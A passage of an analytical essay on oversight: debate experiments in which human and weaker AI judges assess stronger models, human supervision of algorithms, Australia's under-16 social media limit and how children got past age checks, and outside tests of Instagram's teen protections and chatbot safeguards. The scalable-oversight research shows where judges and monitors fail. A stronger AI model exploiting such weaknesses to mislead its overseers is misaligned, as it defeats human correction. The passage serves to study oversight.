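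Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of all those who had read a debate about the question they then answered, 61 per cent were right, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. An overseer could act on confident judgements and look for more evidence on the rest, but this would leave many cases open. Only 28 per cent of the judgements met a confidence threshold of 85, and 75 per cent of those were correct.

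### Voting and discussing

The best results came from majority votes, which Carro and colleagues calculated afterwards from people's individual answers. Part of the gain is arithmetic, because voting exaggerates whichever way a group already leans. If three independent judges each have a 57 per cent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 60 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 43 per cent of the time. A 12-point improvement in individuals therefore becomes an improvement of nearly 18 points in the group. Voting is useful only after something else has made most people more likely to be right than wrong.

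In one experiment, group discussion after a debate did not improve people's accuracy. Participants read the debate, answered, and then talked it over for 3 to 10 minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it, and was 62 per cent after the discussion. On this evidence, a company board that hears two experts disagree should collect each director's view before the directors discuss it.

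Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel of judges and instructed some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. On panels of three that didn't have to agree, a judge that was alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a judge that was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the correct one 18 per cent of the time. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved through discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent. These panels also mixed invented personalities, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

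### When the judge is a weaker AI

People can read only a limited number of debates, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
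| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions from their training, and a judge that is right 85 times out of 100 has far more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. This is therefore a poor test of whether debate can inform an AI judge that lacks the relevant knowledge.

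The researchers tried to create ignorance by instructing the models to hold a particular belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then raised accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o, but it made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had told the models to stay in character, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. An unchanged answer might therefore reflect obedience to the first instruction more than a failure to follow the argument.

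Weak AI judges benefited more in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike Carro's debaters, the critic was free to give its own assessment.

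Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and scored each judge from 0 to 100 on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer incorrect solutions. For example, a critic could give an input on which the proposed program would fail, and the judge could work through it independently.

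Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, summarising the disagreement instead. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. Further rounds of argument after the first objection made no measurable difference.

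A human overseer can apply the same test to an adviser. If the adviser tells a father only that an app is unsafe for children, he has to take the adviser's word for it. If the adviser tells him to open the privacy menu and see that strangers can message his daughter, he can check the claim without knowing how the app works.

The effect of a wider gap between judge and experts is less clear. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which debate succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Yet in Elasky's logic puzzles, debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve 12.5 per cent of the puzzles, to judge solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5 per cent. The results may be compatible. A stronger critic can give the judge more useful information, but a stronger opponent is also better at misleading it, and which effect is larger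 probably depends on whether the judge can check their claims. Carro's human judges presumably faced a wide gap too and still improved, but they were choosing between two short statements of fact, which is much easier than finding the flaw in a long piece of technical work.

### People supervising algorithms

People who oversee AI systems often have to judge an output without hearing anyone argue against it. A doctor accepts or overrules an AI system's diagnosis, and a content moderator accepts or overrules software's decision to flag a post. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reviews experiments in which people in this position accepted outputs that were wrong or overruled outputs that were right.

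Overseers may trust an algorithm too little or too much. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people, including experts, could prefer a human forecast even after seeing that an algorithm was more accurate. But in experiments by Logg and colleagues in 2019, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and when they had forecasting experience. Laux infers that untrained overseers may defer too readily, while experts may make their decisions worse by trusting themselves too much. Green concluded from a 2022 survey of oversight policies that people mostly can't do the supervision these policies require of them, though Laux notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases.

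An overseer can make a good system worse without being especially careless. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 out of 100 decisions right, and its overseer catches half of the ten mistakes but also overrules one in ten of the correct decisions. That fixes 5 decisions and spoils 9, leaving 86 right. An overseer who catches half the mistakes improves the results only if they overrule fewer than 1 in 18 of the correct decisions. This limit gets stricter as the algorithm improves, so an overseer who was useful last year may do harm after an upgrade.

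Laux distinguishes overseers who lack competence from overseers who have the wrong incentives. Those who lack competence may not understand the system, or may trust it too much. Those with the wrong incentives may be bored or short of time, or may be auditors who want the same company to hire them again next year. Laux suggests rotating auditors, but acknowledges that this could make them less competent, because each new auditor has to learn the system.

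The debate experiments address only competence, not incentives, since the participants had no obvious stake in whether an aircraft policy restricted a market. Even parents, who usually want the right thing for their child, have conflicting incentives, such as when they hand over a tablet so they can cook dinner.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can also create a false impression of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

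### Noticing that there is a question

Carro's judges received a question and two possible answers, one of which was true, and heard an equally capable expert argue for each. A parent starts without any of these. The father of the 13-year-old has no reason to ask whether a contact is dangerous if he doesn't know that the contact exists, or that adults approach children in this way. *Challenges faced by parents in preventing online child sexual exploitation and abuse* cites a Malaysian study in which 40 per cent of parents didn't know the term "online grooming".

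Rough figures suggest that a moderately good alarm could help parents as much as a good debate. In the 2010 European survey, about half of the parents whose child had met a given kind of trouble online said it hadn't happened. Suppose that parents who notice a problem respond correctly 41 per cent of the time unaided and 58 per cent of the time after a debate, as Carro's judges did, and that parents who don't notice never respond correctly. Then out of 100 families in trouble, 21 would get the right response without any help. Giving a debate to every parent who had noticed the problem would raise that to 29. Getting 75 parents to notice instead of 50, without any debates, would raise it to 31. The percentages are only placeholders, because judging whether a contact is dangerous is nothing like judging aviation history.

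Debate also requires someone to argue the other side. An experimenter can easily run a second copy of the same AI model to do this, but a platform's critics may have no access to its data. The same problem limits the theory of rival interested parties. A lawsuit is closer to the experiment because it sets a defined question and gives the opponent a reason to look for evidence, but it usually begins after the harm has happened.

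Training may be more useful at the stage before there is anything to debate. The Hong Kong course gave parents a list of questions to ask about online friendships, such as whether the child belonged to any guilds, the groups that players form inside a game. A parent who had never heard of a guild could still ask, and might learn something from the answer. *The Short-term Effects of a Cyberbullying Prevention Intervention for Parents* (Roberto, Eden and colleagues, 2017) tested a cybersafety presentation by the Arizona Attorney General's office on 51 parents. Those who saw it thought their own children more likely to be bullied online, and were more inclined to talk to them about saving the evidence and telling an adult. *Determining the feasibility of an online, media mediation program for parents* (Scull, Malik and Keefe, 2020) reports a similarly small trial, in which parents who used a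 web course about media and sexual health later raised more new topics with their children than parents who only received online resources.

Both studies measured what parents believed, intended or discussed. A better test of whether training helps parents notice incidents would have children report incidents privately, as the matched surveys did, and count how many of those incidents trained and untrained parents had missed.

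## Before and after: age limits enforced by platforms

If parents are hard to train, a legislature can make a decision for them with a proxy rule such as an age limit. Someone still has to determine each user's age, and current laws mostly leave that to the provider.

### How a law about notices produced a minimum age

COPPA allows children to join social networks. It requires a general-interest site to notify parents and get their consent only if the site knows that a user is under 13. Checking that a consenting adult really is the parent takes effort and money. Many sites avoided this by asking for a date of birth, turning away anyone under 13 by that date, and setting a minimum age of 13 in their terms. A child who typed an earlier year got an account without the parental notice that the law was meant to ensure.

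In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,007 US parents of children aged 10 to 14. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55 per cent said their child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13. Of these parents, 82 per cent knew when the child signed up, and 76 per cent helped to create the account. Only about half of all the parents thought Facebook had a minimum age, and about a third of those thought it was a recommendation.

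These parents had the authority to enforce the limit but helped their children get around it, which was not necessarily bad judgment. Congress chose the age of 13 for a law about collecting data, not because it had found that social networks become safe at that age. A mother who opened an account so that her son could see his cousins' photographs may have known more about the risk to him than the lawmakers who set the limit.

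The survey counted only accounts that parents knew about, so the true share of 12-year-olds on Facebook was probably above 55 per cent, and the share of underage accounts that a parent had helped to create was probably lower than the survey found. The survey also took place more than a decade after COPPA came into effect, so it can't show what parents and sites would have done without the law.

A false date of birth also stays on the platform's records. A girl who claims to be 13 when she is 10 will be listed as 16 when she is 13, which is a problem for any country that later raises the limit to 16.

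### Australia's first three months

When Australia began requiring platforms to enforce an age limit in December 2025, eSafety began a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in the weeks before the law took effect, then questioned some of them again in March and April 2026. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the two sets of answers from 803 children who were still under 16.

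| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had used YouTube | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had used TikTok | 35.8% | 34.6% |

Account ownership fell more than use because the law covers only accounts, and children can watch some platforms without logging in or by using somebody else's account. About 13 per cent of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. This group was made up of about 10 per cent of all the children who still used a restricted platform and only about 3 per cent who no longer used any.

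Losing an account may still benefit a child, because strangers have a harder time messaging her when she isn't logged in, and the platform has less history to use in choosing her videos. But parental controls often work through the child's account. If a father has set a time limit on his daughter's account, the limit no longer applies when she watches without logging in.

Officials have often described the law's progress by counting accounts. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocking more than 300,000 others by early March. One child may have several accounts, and some accounts were inactive, so the figures don't measure how many children lost access. They are evidence that the platforms acted, which is how eSafety used them.

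Parents also report a larger drop in account ownership than children do. In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February 2026, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent, a drop of 18 points, compared with 10 in the children's answers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the parents' survey covered younger children and relied on parents' memory of the earlier situation. But parents who didn't know about an account would make the law look more effective than it was.

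Smaller studies suggest that little had changed by the middle of the year. Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities questioned 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, and 105 had kept or created at least one account since the law began. Fifty-seven had lost one, so some must have lost one account but kept or created another. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). The sample was small, and much besides the law could have changed between the two surveys. Commercial data published in August showed that teenagers' TikTok use had fallen by one percentage point, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

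Australian ministers and officials have asked for patience. The government compared the rule to minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*). Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said in August that the aim was long-term cultural change, according to MLex (2026). She also described the fall in account holding as 20 per cent, which is the same 10-point drop as a share of the original 52.4 per cent.

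Some evidence points to the cultural change she has in mind. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. An age limit may help here in a way that training can't, because even a parent who understands an app perfectly has a hard time refusing it when every other child in the class has it. A rule that applies to the whole class makes refusing easier. One parent who had never allowed social media wrote that the law had made "saying no so much easier". Still, news coverage and conversations at school could have produced the same shift even if no accounts had been closed.

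The evaluation found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing, but a change would have been surprising. If losing every account had improved the wellbeing of 13 per cent of children by 0.3 standard deviations, the average for all children would have risen by only 0.04. The statistically significant changes that eSafety detected in average scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether keeping children off social media is good for them.

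### Parents who no longer knew

Before and after the law took effect, eSafety also asked parents whether, to their knowledge, their child had used any social media in the past four weeks. It then looked at the parents whose children said they had used it. There were 703 such families in the first survey and 680 in the second.

| Parents of children who reported using social media | Before | Three months after |
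|---|---|---|
| Definitely knew | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Thought so | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Unaware | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Unaware, child aged 10 to 12 | 35.4% | 49.1% |
| Unaware, child aged 13 to 15 | 13.8% | 20.9% |
| Unaware, daughters | 20.2% | 33.2% |
| Unaware, sons | 26.6% | 33.7% |

The 33.3 per cent is a share of only those families in which the child reported use. As a share of all 803 families, unaware parents rose from roughly 20 to 28 per cent, or from about 164 to 226. If the law caused the whole change, it left about 60 more parents in the sample unaware of what their child was doing, while about 35 fewer children were using the restricted platforms.

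"Unaware" also combines two answers, "No, definitely not" and "Not that I'm aware of". A mother who gives the first is mistaken, while one who gives the second may suspect that she doesn't know and be ready to ask. The share of parents who definitely knew fell by 15 points, which was more than the rise in the share who were unaware, because about a third of the fall went into "I think so".

Some children had also stopped using social media and others had started, so the 680 children weren't simply the original 703 with 23 missing. The published figures for restricted platforms imply that at most about 7 per cent of the sample, or 57 children, had newly started. If all of these had unaware parents, and every child who stopped had a parent who knew, the unaware share would have risen to about 32 per cent without any parent going from knowing to not knowing. That combination is unlikely, but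 a comparison limited to children who reported use both times would rule out this explanation.

eSafety reported that the decline in awareness was evident only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Unawareness rose in all four groups, and in the other two the rise simply failed to reach eSafety's strict threshold for statistical significance. The rise for daughters was about 6 points larger than the rise for sons, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Parents of sons had known less to begin with, and the two groups ended up almost level.

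The evaluation has no control group, because the law began everywhere in Australia on the same day, but parents' answers about other technologies partly serve as one. eSafety asked parents the same question about messaging, online games and AI chatbots, and found no change in how many were unaware of their child's use. This counts against explanations that should affect every kind of use, such as parents tiring of the survey or seeing less of their children once the school term had started. The cause of the fall in awareness seems to be specific to social media.

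Several explanations remain. Children may have become more secretive. One parent told eSafety that a child had removed the apps and later gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Parents may have assumed that the law was working. They may also have known that an account had closed without realising that the child was still watching. Ten per cent of children went from having an account to using platforms without one, which would be enough to explain the whole rise. Or parents may have known and not wanted to say so in a government survey, because they were embarrassed or didn't know that the law has no penalty for parents.

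Parents' awareness may also have been unusually high in the first survey. A national publicity campaign about the law had started in October 2025, and eSafety suggested that the coverage might have raised awareness temporarily. Awareness could then have been returning to its normal level by the second survey. A third survey, taken before the campaign, would have settled this.

Children's reluctance to admit use works in the opposite direction. As in other matched surveys, children who hide their use from both their parents and the interviewer make parents look better informed than they are. If the law made children warier of interviewers, the true number of unaware parents rose by more than the table shows.

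These explanations call for different remedies. Parents who assume that the law has worked need to hear that it often hasn't. Children who hide their use need assurance that they can ask for help without losing their account. eSafety had anticipated the second problem in its own complaints service. When a child under 16 reports bullying or the misuse of an intimate image, eSafety doesn't tell the platform that the child's account is underage. The number of such complaints involving underage accounts didn't change notably in January and February 2026 compared with a year earlier. It is mildly reassuring that children still seem willing to complain, but the steady number could also mean that harm increased and children reported a smaller share of it.

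### What the technology could do and what platforms did with it

*Age assurance* is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from checking identity documents to analysing a face with software. Before the law took effect, the Australian government sponsored a trial of such methods. According to eSafety's summary, estimating age from a face was popular and effective, particularly for confirming that someone was well above or below an age limit. Errors were more common close to the limit.

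Both halves of that finding can be true of the same software. Suppose its estimates vary around a person's true age with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It would misclassify fewer than 1 in 200 children aged exactly 12 as 16 or older, but 9 per cent of those aged exactly 14 and 25 per cent of those aged exactly 15. If a platform required an estimated age of at least 18, the pass rate for those 15-year-olds would fall to about 2 per cent. But the platform would also turn away about nine in ten people who had just turned 16, and would have to offer them another way to prove their age.

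For this reason, eSafety advised platforms to use several checks in succession, moving to a stronger one if doubt remained. By March 2026 it had found that some platforms did much less.

| Situation | What eSafety advised | What it found on some platforms |
|---|---|---|
| A new user gives a date of birth | Don't rely on it alone | No further check at or near sign-up, on most platforms |
| A child fails a check and tries again | Good practice allows no more than five attempts | Ten or more attempts |
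| A user who passed a face scan still seems to be under 16 | Require a stronger check, such as a bank or identity check | The same face scan again |
| A would-be user gives an age under 16 | Stop them from simply trying again with another date | A block that lasted only hours |
| A parent reports an underage child | Make reporting easy, and let a report trigger an age check | A demand for proof such as a lawyer's letter |

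Repeated attempts can defeat even fairly good software. If a 15-year-old has a 25 per cent chance of passing each age check, and the attempts are independent, she has a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts and a 94 per cent chance in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because she has the same face every time, but she can change the lighting, her expression or her make-up.

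At least one platform had also invited users who had given an age under 16 to take an age check if that age was wrong. It told eSafety that it wanted to avoid shutting out people who had made a mistake. But the invitation also gave a 15-year-old who had told the truth a reason to try a face scan, since it might estimate her age as 16 or over.

Most children didn't have to fool the software. Among those who still had an account in the evaluation, 50.2 per cent said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to verify their age, while 18.2 per cent said that a check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4 per cent had used a VPN (a virtual private network, which can make a phone appear to be in another country), and 10.9 per cent said that a parent had helped. A commercial survey by Pureprofile similarly found that 31 per cent of children had ever faced a face-scan age check, and that nearly half of those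 said they had passed as over 16, as reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026).

The 50.2 per cent combines answers about different platforms, so a child with three accounts could count if only one platform hadn't asked. On individual platforms, the figure ranged from 28 per cent for Facebook to 49 per cent for YouTube. "The platform hasn't asked" may also sometimes describe the same event as "my account says I'm 16 or older", an answer that 37.1 per cent gave, because a platform has no obvious reason to ask a user whose account already gives that age. Some of these false ages probably date from when children had to claim to be 13. eSafety gives the example of a child who signed up at 12 with a false age of 14, and so counted as 16 when the law began.

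In that example, the child's mother also reports the account and supplies a name and date of birth, but the platform requires a lawyer's letter proving that she is the parent, so she gives up. A parent knows her child's age, so a platform that rejects her report is turning down better information than its software can produce. Some caution is sensible, because a malicious classmate could report a 17-year-old. But some platforms asked for less proof than a lawyer's letter from an adult who vouched that a child was over 16. The better platforms responded to a report by running an age check, which protects a wrongly reported 17-year-old without ignoring the mother.

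The trial and the compliance update are therefore consistent. The trial examined what the methods could do, while the update describes when platforms chose to use them and how many chances they gave. A legislature that read only the trial could easily have expected too much from the law. Some of the remedies also need very little technical knowledge. For example, an official can see that software shouldn't get ten tries at estimating someone's age, even without understanding how it makes the estimate.

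### Proving that a platform did too little

The regulator's task gets harder in court. To win a penalty, eSafety has to prove that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps", not just that it has many users under 16. eSafety explained in July that this means analysing which steps were available to each provider, how effective and costly they would have been, and which ones the provider took. With an age limit, parents don't have to judge harm themselves, but the regulator has to argue about engineering with companies that know their own systems far better than it does.

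In March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by mid-year. In July it was still gathering evidence. The government had announced in June that it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let eSafety demand documents from the platforms and outside firms, such as age-check suppliers and app store operators (AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, and the Commissioner could also summon current and former employees for questioning, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview with the communications minister, Anika Wells.

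The power to get evidence may matter as much as the larger fine, because a higher chance of being caught also deters a company, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model. An outside firm that runs face scans may know how many attempts a platform allowed. The firm isn't neutral, because it wants the platform's business, but the platform would take a risk by giving eSafety a number that doesn't match the firm's records.

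In the interview, which Bloomberg published on 20 October, Wells said she expected the Commissioner to take the five services to the Federal Court, but nobody had yet filed a case, Stanciuc reported. By Meta's own count in August, it had shut off over 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts because it judged their owners to be under 16, and its figure for the first year was 1.5 million (iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). Meta argues that phones' operating systems or app stores should supply a single reliable age signal to every app, so that each platform wouldn't have to guess separately. Apple already offers apps the age range of a device's user, but eSafety found in March that some platforms hadn't adopted such signals, including some that had spent years arguing for app stores to do more. eSafety didn't name the platforms.

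### Britain, the American states and where users go

If a law makes some providers check ages, users can go to others that don't. In Australia, the share of children using Pinterest, which the age limit didn't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent between two surveys, and the share using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place during the school year, so the season may explain part of these increases. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1 to 9.4 per cent, although the limit covered it.

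Britain has required age checks since 25 July 2025 for pornography and some other kinds of harmful content. The limit for pornography is 18, which is easier to enforce against younger children than a limit of 16 because a 13-year-old's face is less likely to pass for 18. Ofcom's *Online Nation* report for 2025 found that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November. Some of the new users were presumably teenagers, but others may have been adults who didn't want to show a pornography site their passport. The figures don't separate the two groups or show how many children saw less pornography.

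The United States allows a better comparison, because some states passed age-verification laws for pornography sites while others didn't. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used a synthetic control. For a state with a law, this method takes states without such a law, weights them so that their combined Google searches follow the same course as that state's before the law, and uses this mix to estimate what would have happened without the law. For example, if searches for a site fell from 100 to 54 in the state but rose from 100 to 110 in the mix, the law's estimated effect would be a 51 per cent drop, because 54 is 51 per cent below 110.

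Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were about 51 per cent lower than in the comparison. Pornhub had complied with the laws, often by blocking the whole state. Searches for XVideos, a large site that didn't comply, were about 48 per cent higher, and searches for VPNs were about 24 per cent higher. The percentages for the two sites have different baselines, so they don't cancel out. If people had made 100 searches for Pornhub and 40 for XVideos, for example, searches for Pornhub would have fallen by 51 and searches for XVideos would have risen by 19.

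A synthetic control deals with national trends and seasons much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it can't improve the data. Google's search figures don't show who is searching, so adults could account for most of the drop. People can also visit a site without searching for it. The study does establish that some demand moved towards a provider that ignored the law. The age limit led children who moved with it to a site with no age check and possibly weaker rules about what it shows. A regulator that looks only at compliant sites would record this shift as a success.

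## Product tests: what outsiders find by using a service as a child would

Outsiders can find out whether a particular protection works by using the service themselves. They open test accounts that give a child's age, do what a child might do, and record whether the protections the company promised appear. They also open accounts as a parent or a stranger to learn what those users can do. Surveys and search data show what people did after a law or a new setting was introduced, but not whether a particular protection works.

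Product tests need no access to the company's systems, and the simplest need hardly any technical knowledge. At a trial in New Mexico in May 2026, a courtroom demonstration showed how hard it was to find Meta's reports on how common violations of its rules are. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section that holds them, and in the app a user had to go through a menu, a help page and a button for the community guidelines. The judge concluded that the reports weren't easily accessible, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

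### Instagram's safety tools in 2025

In September 2024, Meta announced that it would automatically place teenagers on Instagram in "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and limit messages and sensitive content. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director whom Tech Policy Press describes as a whistleblower and safety advocate, tested Instagram's safety tools in March 2025. He tested them again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University.

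Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports tests of 47 of 53 safety announcements on Meta's website. The testers left out four that weren't mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons. They set up the teenagers' accounts with every default in place, as if a parent had just handed over a new phone, and tried them immediately and again after two weeks. They also played a supervising parent and a malicious stranger, and kept screen recordings.

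A tool got a red grade if it was no longer available or if a tester could get round it in under three minutes. Yellow meant it worked but had a serious limitation, such as the user having to find it and switch it on. Green meant it worked as Meta described. The second row of the table comes from subtracting the first row from the totals.

| Type of tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
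| Inappropriate contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content, time spent and age checks | 23 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

In March, an adult test account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta seems to have fixed the fault later, but the testers saw no sign that it had blocked or deleted their existing conversations. Instagram also encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and any adult they followed could then message them. A filter for offensive language let one teenage account send another a bullying message without a warning.

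Daily Sabah reported that some tools did work, including one that silences notifications at night and one that requires parents to approve changes to a child's settings. In the summer of 2025, a father could have relied on these two tools but not on the language filter.

Meta said the report misrepresents its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. The recordings are good evidence for the individual failures. The totals are easier to dispute, because the 47 items are announcements, and some describe changes to an existing tool, while others describe tools that Meta has since dropped. So 64 per cent red doesn't mean that 64 per cent of a teenager's current protections fail. The count also gives a discontinued reminder as much weight as a fault that lets strangers in.

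The grading is also strict. A tool that stopped nine teenagers out of ten would get red if a tester could get round it in two minutes. A tool that reduced harm without preventing it, as a seat belt does, could get yellow at best. Fairplay and its partners campaign for stronger laws, so they have a reason to prefer a strict standard, though Cybersecurity for Democracy doesn't endorse legislation.

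How much one failure proves depends on what the company promised. If it said strangers can't message a teenager, a single message from a stranger disproves the claim. If it said it filters common insults, one missed insult proves much less, and testers would have to send many messages to estimate how often the filter fails.

Fairplay acknowledges that its tests don't measure how often teenagers come to harm, and recommends large surveys for that. But tests can reveal problems that users have stopped reporting, because testers don't have to wait for complaints. Time describes research in which 56 per cent of teenage Instagram users said they hadn't reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now".

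### New Mexico's decoy accounts

In 2023, investigators for New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for four fictional children. They gave Meta adult dates of birth but made it obvious in other ways that the users were young. One account posted about losing a baby tooth and starting seventh grade. According to Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety*, the state alleged in its lawsuit that the accounts received child sex images and offers to pay for sex. Two days after investigators created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl, Meta's software recommended an account that posted adult pornography and had more than 119,000 followers. The investigators reported some of what they found, including images that seemed to show naked underage girls, and Meta's systems often classified the images as acceptable.

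One of the fictional children, a 13-year-old called Issa Bee, quickly gained more than 6,700 followers, most of them men aged 18 to 40. One man offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby" (Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation*).

Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff objected at the trial that the investigators had deliberately bypassed Facebook's safeguards by listing Issa as an adult. He also said they had used a real woman's photograph, without telling her, in an account that communicated with a suspected child predator. Huff argued that a simple web search could have led the man to her, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico claims Meta ‘puts profits over safety’ as trial begins*.

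As Huff's objection about her age implies, the decoys can't test the protections that Meta applies to teenagers' accounts, because Meta's records listed these users as adults. They do test whether Meta notices a child who has lied about her age and what happens to her if it doesn't. This case is realistic because so many children give a false age. Béjar and his colleagues used accounts registered as belonging to teenagers under 18, so Meta could have passed one investigation and failed the other.

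The decoys probably also attracted more offenders than an ordinary girl would. The investigators hinted that one decoy's mother might be trafficking her, which would interest the people they were looking for. Issa's 6,700 followers therefore show what can happen to a child online, but can't be used to predict what will happen to a typical 13-year-old. The reports to Meta are better evidence in this respect, because an image of a naked child breaks the rules no matter whose account receives it.

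A separate undercover operation, begun in December 2023, showed that some of the danger extended offline. Fortune (2024) reported that three men faced charges the following May after connecting with decoy accounts. In WBUR's *Meta goes to trial in New Mexico over child-exploitation claims* (2026), Torrez said the men had come to a motel expecting to have sex with children, and that Meta already knew about their inappropriate interactions with minors.

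Evidence from such tests may not reach a jury. *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Meta got most of the information about the state's civil investigation into child abuse material thrown out. The state still won, with help from internal documents and expert witnesses.

### Parental controls on AI chatbots

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Meta says parents who supervise a Teen Account on Instagram can now see which topics their teenager has asked Meta's chatbot about in the past seven days. A tester can check a tool like this by holding prepared conversations on the teenager's account and comparing them with what appears on the parent's screen.

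The comparison has to cover whether a parent who saw only the labels could pick out the conversation they should discuss with their child, as well as whether a topic appears. A label such as "health" could be accurate for both a question about a sprained ankle and a week of questions about eating less, so a parent would learn little from it. The prepared conversations should include some about everyday troubles, which parents seemed especially likely to miss in Berkane and colleagues' Reddit study.

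Chatbots also need more repeated testing than most software, because they can answer the same message differently each time. If a safeguard fails in 1 conversation out of 20, a tester who tries ten conversations has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Even a safeguard that fails in a quarter of conversations has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row.

Alerts are even harder to judge from test accounts, because testers choose how many of their conversations are serious. Suppose a system sends an alert for 90 per cent of serious conversations and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If a tester holds 100 of each, the parent's account will receive 95 alerts, and 90 of them will be right. Now suppose only 1 in 100 of real teenagers' conversations is serious. Out of 1,000 conversations, the system will flag 9 serious ones and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of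 the alerts will be right. Parents could soon start ignoring the alerts, even though the system did very well in the test.

Testers should also try things the company didn't intend. The New Mexico judge noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers didn't use its chatbots as instructed, even though it had presented much evidence of teenagers working around its safety tools. He thought anyone should expect teenagers to use chatbots mischievously. His judgment of August 2026 ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. Testers who asked only polite questions about homework could not tell whether Meta had complied.

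### From a test to a requirement

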